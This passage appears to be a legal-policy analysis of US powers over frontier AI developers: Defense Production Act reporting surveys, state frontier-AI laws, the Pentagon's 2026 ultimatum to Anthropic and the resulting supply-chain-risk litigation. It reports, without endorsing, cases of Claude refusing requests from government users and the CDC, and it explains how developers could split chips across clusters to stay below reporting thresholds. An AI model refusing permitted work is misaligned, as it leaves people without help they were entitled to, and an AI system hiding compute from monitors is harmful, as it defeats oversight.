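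AI companies objected to details of the proposal but not to compulsory reporting itself. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, some clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to keep safe, reliable and effective AI available. Bullock thought a lawsuit was unlikely because it would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule, and the leading ones had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

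### Was a survey power stretched into regulation?

Critics argued that the Biden administration was using a law about industrial production to regulate AI. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, told BIS that the DPA was an emergency statute and that officials should not use it outside emergencies for purposes unrelated to defense production. The Act's text does not support such a narrow reading, because it expressly refers to meeting defense requirements in peacetime and defines national defense to include much more than weapons.

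Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, made a more careful case. Section 705 gives the president wide discretion, but only to gather information for administering the DPA. Mehra argued that the Act's purpose is to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs for defense, that AI was not in short supply, and that the reports seemed more useful for designing future regulation than for producing or protecting anything. Mehra cited *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court required a clear connection between a president's order and the purposes of the law behind it.

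Some of Mehra's evidence is weaker than the legal argument. The paper quotes the order's concerns about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, but these come from the order's general statements of policy. Its reporting section concerned training, security and dangerous capabilities. Mehra also suggested that the order might be economically important enough to trigger the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear permission from Congress before an agency uses a power of great economic or political significance. Yet BIS expected the new reports to take all companies a combined 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. Mehra feared that compliance would delay new products, but the proposed rule did not require developers to pause while BIS read their answers.

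Bullock defended the rule mainly on the wording of section 705, which does not limit surveys to a single occasion or to traditional weapons industries. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, had written in 2021 that the section "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", though he predicted that its use on AI companies would be controversial. BIS had surveyed the AI industry under this power once before, in 1994.

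Earlier surveys are better precedents for the January 2024 questionnaire than for the proposed permanent system. BIS had typically used them to study an industry for a limited time and then write an assessment, whereas the proposed rule had no end date and let BIS keep changing the questions. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705, saying they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Congress largely answered that objection in 2003 by amending the Act to expressly authorize industry studies, but it didn't settle whether a study can continue indefinitely.

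The administration's explanations also gave critics some support. In the proposed rule, BIS tied each category of information to defense, saying the government needed to know which models were available, reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and what dangers to expect from models in hostile hands. But BIS also said in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), that the information was vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Buchanan, too, had presented the first survey as a check on products before their public release. A court might have read these statements as describing a safety regulator.

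The disagreement is more about how closely the reports served national defense than about whether the government could demand them. Mehra accepted that President Trump could probably require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats. Based on the Act's text, the government had a strong case for the first survey and a somewhat weaker one for open-ended quarterly questions, though no court ruled on either.

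The defense rationale also connected reporting to the government's other powers. BIS wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that American models "are available to the defense industrial base". Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, predicted that officials would use the answers to find models secure enough for defense work and gaps that public money could fill. Officials could also use the answers to decide which company should receive a rated order under Title I, so reporting could help the government make further demands on developers.

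### What remains after the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, almost a year after the first survey. Three days later he ordered officials to review what agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy. The proposed rule never took effect, so AI developers never had to file the quarterly reports.

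Trump's decision did not change section 705, so another president could issue a similar order, or Commerce could send AI companies a new survey under its existing authority. Even if Congress lets the DPA expire on December 11, 2026, this power may last two years longer, because section 705 lets the president gather information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". However, the Act's expiry clause does not list section 705 among the permanent provisions, so a company could argue that the two-year extension expires with the Act.

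H.R. 7688 would give the committee that coordinates use of the DPA a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defense. The Congressional Research Service's account of the bill mentions no new duty for developers to report training runs.

The federal government now relies on a voluntary arrangement for early access to models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so developers can formally refuse. They may feel less free to do so in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November the administration was still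 refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Access to a finished model lets officials run their own tests, which Biden's reporting system did not allow. But it comes much later than a report on a planned training run. The framework also depends on a release date, which may never come if a developer keeps a model for its own research or trains one only for an intelligence agency.

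States have meanwhile passed compulsory reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and manage serious risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. The law defines a frontier model using the same threshold as Biden's order, 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, so officials receive some information even if a model is never released.

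New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

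### What a treaty monitor could learn

Biden's reporting system could have given the monitors of an AI agreement a useful starting point if the US government had shared the reports. Inspectors could have compared the reported locations of clusters with satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. They could also have checked whether reported training runs accounted for the available computing power. Over a 90-day quarter, a cluster at the reporting threshold can perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% utilization. If its owner reported a single run of 10<sup>26</sup>, inspectors could ask how it had used the other two-thirds. That computing power might have gone to an undeclared run, or equally to customer traffic or small experiments.

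The thresholds in Biden's order would have been too high for some treaties that cap AI training. A training run could be fifty times Scher and colleagues' cap and still not be reportable. A company could also keep its chips out of the cluster reports by splitting them among several clusters, each below 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, as long as no fast network connected them. A government that joined such a treaty would have to lower both thresholds, which would require far more companies to report.

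State laws offer foreign monitors some information that does not have to come through the federal government. Anyone can read a published safety framework, and the Illinois audits will bring outsiders into the largest companies. But frameworks mostly explain how a developer plans to manage risks and do not provide a full list of training runs. Incident reports arrive only when something has gone wrong.

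Under section 705, by contrast, the detailed reports go to the developer's own government. The section's confidentiality rule would prevent officials from giving them to foreign inspectors unless the president determined that withholding them would harm the national defense. The president could therefore release only the reports that showed compliance. If the government had ordered a training run that the treaty forbade, the developer could report it accurately and on time to the Commerce Department, and the treaty's other members would still not know about it.

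## Could the Act force a developer to lift its usage restrictions or retrain its model?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) almost certainly lets the government buy a developer's existing model ahead of other customers. Lawyers disagree about whether it also lets the government remove the developer's usage restrictions, and the case for forcing a developer to retrain its model is weaker still. No court has ruled on these questions. The government came closest to raising them in February 2026, when it gave Anthropic an ultimatum.

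### The ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. National security customers had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

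In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, although such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. On surveillance, Amodei objected that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a powerful model could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life, which a promise to use Claude lawfully would not have prevented.

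Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from specified government work. Or he might instead invoke the DPA to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. A senior Pentagon official said the military would then use the company's tools "if they want to or not", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

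Amodei publicly refused two days later. He called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

Hegseth's threat did not itself create a duty under the Act. An agency would have had to place a rated order or issue an allocation order, and there is no public record that any agency did either. In its ruling of August 27, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California said Hegseth had "proposed" using the Act, and no order under it appears among the actions that Anthropic challenged. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported in September that experts still considered such powers untested against frontier models. The government instead blacklisted Anthropic from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld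 the blacklisting, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). President Trump did invoke the Act in June 2026, but to increase munitions production, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

It is unclear exactly what Hegseth would have ordered. According to the court, he spoke of compelling Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make the company adapt the model itself, without any safeguards. The law treats these two demands differently.

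### Priority access to the existing model

The Pentagon would have had a stronger case under the Act if it had only wanted to use Claude ahead of Anthropic's other customers. Section 101(a) expressly lets the president put defense contracts first, and Rozenshtein notes that agencies regularly use this power to buy software and IT services. The Biden administration also used the Act to collect reports on AI training, which makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all.

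The company's best textual argument depends on the word "under" in section 101(a), which gives priority to performance under contracts or orders. Baker (2021) points out in *A DPA for the 21st Century* that this could imply an existing contract, so that the government could speed up work a company had agreed to do but could not force it into a new agreement. Baker thinks the text supports either reading. However, the same sentence of the Act lets the president "require acceptance" of contracts, which would add little if it covered only contracts a company had already accepted. The argument would also have given Anthropic little protection until its existing agreement with the Pentagon ended.

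A priority rating would have sped up delivery of Claude but left both restrictions in the contract, so it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the regulation reproduced by FEMA, a supplier may not give a rated order worse terms than comparable unrated orders, but the rule does not entitle the government to better terms than other customers get.

### The same model without the restrictions

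Removing the restrictions from the contract would not have changed the software. The district court found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means, because it could not see the military's prompts, or alter a model or shut it down once the military had deployed it. The Pentagon could have asked Claude to help with a forbidden use, although doing so would have broken the agreement.

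These facts help the government, whose lawyers could argue that Claude has the same weights and capabilities with or without the restrictions, so the Pentagon is asking for something Anthropic already supplies. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein quotes Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, as saying that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

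If the government tried to do this with a rated order, the current regulation would favor Anthropic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may reject a rated order from a buyer who will not or cannot accept the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic had relaxed many terms for the military, but it had kept these two restrictions in every version of the military policy. That record would help it show that the terms were regularly established rather than invented to obstruct the Pentagon. But Commerce can set this right aside, and Bullock warned that the government might try to overrule a rejection, according to Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026).

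The wording on allocation orders is broader. Section 101(a) lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. Government lawyers could argue that the absence of usage restrictions is one such condition. Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably favors the government. Baker describes it as the sort of wording that executive branch lawyers slip into legislation unnoticed.

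Anthropic could still argue, among other things, that allocating something usually means deciding who gets it and how much they get. A condition on an allocation might therefore control the distribution of Claude without changing the promises that customers make to Anthropic.

Anthropic could also argue that nothing was in short supply. The Commerce Department's policy in the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (2026) treats allocation as a response to insufficient supply, and the Pentagon already had Claude. The government might answer that there was a shortage of capable models that were both ready for classified work and free of restrictions. At the time, Claude was the only model in use on classified systems, and a defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". But Hegseth had told Anthropic at the February meeting that the department had many other vendors to choose from,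 which would have made it hard for the government to argue in court that there was a shortage.

The regulation on allocation orders also supports Anthropic's position. According to the eCFR, it forbids a company to impose terms on allocated services that differ from those it used before it received the order, so Anthropic would have complied by leaving its restrictions unchanged. This argument is good against an order under the present regulation, but it would fail if Commerce changed the regulation and a court accepted the broad reading of the Act.

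Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more confident that Anthropic would win. He told the Associated Press that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service and that doing so seemed "very out of bounds under the text of the law". That lack of precedent counts for less here because officials have so rarely used the allocation power. Removing contract terms is still the government's most plausible route to unrestricted use of a model, and the Act's wording supports it better than the regulation's does.

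### A retrained model

Lifting the contractual restrictions might not have been enough, because a model's training or built-in safeguards can also make it refuse some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. If Claude Gov had refused to help with targeting, the Pentagon would have needed a model with different training.

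The government's best textual argument is that retraining Claude could count as a "service" under the Act, which defines "services" to include the development of a "critical technology item" and lets the president designate technologies as critical. Baker adds that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to believe that companies must accept contracts even for products they do not ordinarily make. Section 101(a) requires only that the president find the company capable of the work, and Anthropic is plainly capable of training Claude.

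This argument has a gap, because the definition of services describes the kinds of work a contract may cover but doesn't settle who has to accept the contract. The regulation lets a company reject an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed", again unless Commerce directs otherwise. Government lawyers could answer that Anthropic regularly trains models and had already made one for national security customers, so tailoring a model is a service it performs.

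Anthropic's best response would be that the Pentagon was ordering a model that did not exist. According to the district court, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. A defense consultant suggested a different argument to Axios, that the Act speeds up production of commercially available goods, whereas Claude for government is custom-built. That argument is less persuasive because section 101(a) is not limited to commercially available goods, and the military often needs equipment that nobody else buys.

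The COVID-19 pandemic provides a partial precedent. General Motors and Ford, which do not ordinarily make ventilators, produced them with companies that do. Baker thinks officials resolved such problems case by case, which leaves open whether they could have forced an unwilling carmaker to do the same. If Congress wants companies to accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, Baker writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

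Under the major questions doctrine, courts sometimes require clear authorization from Congress. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that Congress has already given this authorization, because the DPA is openly a law for directing private companies. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorized some compulsion, but thinks this argument weakens as demands move further from priority access to existing products. Anthropic would also have to explain why a dispute over a $200 million agreement was a major question. It would probably argue that a ruling for the government could let officials order any company to redesign any product with a use in national defense.

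#### The Apple cases

The government has tried before to make a technology company write software that weakened its own product. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write code that would disable an iPhone's protection against repeated passcode guesses. The iPhone was a county-owned work phone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Apple fought the order, arguing that the software would endanger its other customers and that forcing it to write code would be compelled speech.

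Two weeks later the magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock another iPhone, in a drug case, because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority the government wanted. No appeals court settled the disagreement. The FBI opened the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its demand. It also got into the New York phone without Apple's help.

The New York ruling could help Anthropic only to a limited extent. Unlike the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on in that case, the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to accept contracts. Rozenshtein thinks courts might still be reluctant to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

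#### Compelled speech

Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment. On this view, training is a series of editorial choices, and forcing a developer to train away its model's refusals would make the developer express values it rejects. If the argument succeeded, it would defeat the order even if the DPA covered retraining, because a statute cannot override the Constitution.

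The main recent precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court recognized that some of this curation is protected expression, even when algorithms carry it out, but sent the cases back to lower courts for further analysis. Several justices doubted how far this protection should extend. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still apply if a platform let an AI tool decide what to remove.

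Anthropic could reply that its staff decide what values to train into Claude. The government would probably answer that a model on a closed military network has no public audience, and that nobody would mistake its output for Anthropic's opinions. Amodei's explanation of the weapons restriction might help the government, because an objection that a model is unreliable sounds more like an engineering concern than expression. The surveillance restriction is easier to present as a matter of values. Whether training counts as speech is unsettled, so a cautious company would put its arguments about the DPA first.

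### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Officials defended the ultimatum partly as a matter of democratic control. President Trump wrote on February 27 that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and contrasted the president with "unelected tech executives".

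The argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander cannot easily rely on a tool if its maker might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

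Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and accepted that it could choose another contractor. The disagreement was therefore about whether the government can force a sale when it dislikes the seller's terms. Democratic control does not settle that question, because Congress is elected too and the president has only the powers over companies that Congress or the Constitution provides. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a joint statement with Senator Andy Kim, said Congress had not passed the DPA to help officials "extort American companies".

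Rozenshtein argues that Congress, not the Pentagon or Anthropic, should write the rules for military AI. If Congress had set limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been more willing to sell without adding its own. It would also have been clearer what a contract allowing "any lawful use" permitted.

### How a developer would fight an order

A developer could first reject a rated order in writing, giving its grounds under the regulation. If Commerce overruled it, Bullock expects the developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. Complying would protect its executives from prosecution, since willful refusal is a crime. Baker notes that section 706 of the Act lets federal courts block government action as well as enforce it. A judge would consider whether the developer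 was likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that a later ruling could not repair, and how a delay would affect national defense.

Compliance under protest would work differently for the two disputed demands. Anthropic could have lifted its contractual restrictions by signing an amendment and stating its objection. A court could later have restored the terms, but it could not have undone what the military did with Claude in the meantime. Anthropic might never have learned what the military did, because it could not see the prompts.

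Retraining a model takes longer than lifting usage restrictions, which would give a judge more time to act. But if the developer finished retraining before winning in court, it would have created the model it objected to, and the military might already have a copy. The developer would therefore have strong reason to seek a restraining order before training began.

Neither side could predict the result with much confidence. Baker found surprisingly little litigation under the DPA outside foreign investment screening, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and an official who described an urgent military need might persuade a court to leave an order in place during the case.

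### Why an untested power can work as a threat

This uncertainty hurts a company more than it hurts the government. Hegseth could make the threat without drafting an order or defending one in court. Anthropic had three days to decide whether to risk a lawsuit, possible criminal penalties and the loss of a large customer, while its competitors were accepting the Pentagon's terms. Dodge told the Associated Press that the administration was counting on such pressures to make the company give in by Friday.

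Officials also have a reason to avoid issuing the order. If they lose in court, every other developer learns that it can refuse the same demand. As long as nobody tests the power, officials can keep citing the broadest reading of the Act in negotiations.

Threatening to use the Act also has drawbacks. Hegseth's threat was harder to believe because he was also threatening to declare Anthropic a security risk. Warren and Kim warned, months before Congress had to renew the Act, that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Anthropic held out, but the government did not give up its claim to the power. In September 2026, according to Phillips, President Trump still maintained that the DPA and other existing laws were enough to control AI threats. A developer with less money or fewer other customers might sign before the deadline, and outsiders would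 see only a revised contract.

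## What happened when a US developer refused?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government did not force it to supply Claude without its restrictions, but instead tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and every business that works with the military. Anthropic sued in two courts. A judge in California struck down the broadest measures as illegal retaliation, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate decision to exclude Claude from Pentagon work, and that exclusion is still in force.

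### The ban and the boycott

Amodei rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on February 26. President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He wrote that if the company was unhelpful during those months, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply".

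A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a bootmaker with an Army contract from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

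Agencies began to comply that day, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The federal housing finance regulator, which has no military role, also dropped the company's products.

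Several other developers had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. As the government cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. That criticism came from a competitor and doesn't establish how much control OpenAI gave up. Having other suppliers made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic and reduced its need to compel the company under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

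### Two designations under two laws

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010, when it was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts in military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives agency heads a similar but broader power.

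| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
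| Which court heard the challenge | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

The section 3252 designation barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Under section 4713, an agency can refuse to contract with a supplier and can stop its other contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. Under either section, the official must first find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from the department's systems within 180 days.

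Neither law authorized the boycott Hegseth had announced. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and work for other federal agencies, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They said the section 3252 designation did not even stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general license, to write software for a military system. The Pentagon might forbid that too, but only under some other authority.

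### Judge Lin's judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the California court blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation on March 26, while the case continued. On August 27 she ruled that all three were unlawful.

The boycott was the easiest issue to decide because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it. They asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. She declined, noting that the Pentagon could enforce the order by quietly refusing future contracts to companies that ignored it.

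#### Retaliation

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the statements.

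Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The Pentagon's only written analysis of the risk was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was dealing with the department "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

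The timing also hurt the government. Anthropic's restrictions had been in its military contracts for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

The government answered that refusing the contract terms would have led to the same result even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. Lin found that this conflicted with another filing, in which the government said the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract allowed. If that was the real concern, accepting the terms on February 27 would not have helped the company.

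#### Due process and the statute

Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before blacklisting it. She thought a hearing could have corrected Michael's mistaken claim that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The company has no access to the model once the military has deployed it. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with future versions. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, so no emergency justified skipping a hearing.

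Lin held that Congress's concern in section 3252 was hidden sabotage by hostile parties, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth's notices to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment even though the department's regulations gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence.

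#### The freedom to choose another supplier

Lin's order lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. A developer that refuses the government's terms can lose the contract, but under Lin's reasoning officials can't punish it for criticizing them.

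Anthropic lost some arguments. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to issue the order. She also ruled for some agencies on certain claims because they had taken only temporary steps or none.

### The appeals court's ruling

The 2018 law requires companies to bring challenges under section 4713 directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to file a separate case there. On April 8, three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

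On September 25, the same D.C. Circuit judges upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined.

#### Katsas's reasoning

Katsas began with the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas counted this as manipulation even if the company means well. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on an AI news site.

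Katsas then found that the Pentagon had reason to worry. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a dispute over a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court linked the dispute to the contractor Palantir and the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. According to Lin's judgment, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of its tools, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

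Anthropic also pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with the company completely instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered the company's response and refused on June 3 to change its decision. Katsas thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, and that the need to act quickly justified holding it after the decision.

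On free speech, he agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. But he concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

#### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" more narrowly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she argued that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in its contract.

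She also argued that, under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The case matters to other developers because, although the 2018 law does not order anyone to supply a model, on the majority's interpretation it lets officials impose a serious penalty on companies that refuse their terms.

#### How far the two courts disagree

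Both rulings can stand because the laws define supply chain risk differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252, according to Bot Mutiny. Before the ruling, the Pentagon argued that the two designations were separate actions with different scopes and procedures (MLex, 2026).

The judges disagreed about why the government acted and whether it had to act so quickly, perhaps partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott announced in insulting posts, which were hard to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and a purchaser has an obvious interest in which products it uses.

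### The government's case

The government's best argument starts from the fact that no company has a right to sell to the military. A commander planning a rescue has to know beforehand that the software will do what the mission requires. If its maker has trained it to refuse some tasks without making the limits clear, the commander may discover them only when lives are at stake. Reuters reported that Katsas called this "deeply sobering".

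Testing reduces the danger, but it cannot cover every situation in a war. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier never plans sabotage.

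Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have solved the problem either, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. The department needed some way to reach those products. A supplier that officials wrongly exclude loses money, but a model that fails in combat can get people killed. Judges who can't easily assess military needs have good reason to let elected leaders and their appointees decide which of these risks to take.

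These arguments are a convincing reason for the Pentagon to stop relying on Claude, but a less convincing reason to call Anthropic uniquely dangerous. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same concern would apply to its replacement. Officials also kept working with the company. In April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

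The arguments also do little to justify the wider measures. A housing regulator does not need software that works in combat, and the bootmaker's customer emails do not pass through a weapons system. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that national security required such broad restrictions.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that the Pentagon had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings.

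Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. ("En banc" means before the full court.) Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are limited evidence for a prediction.

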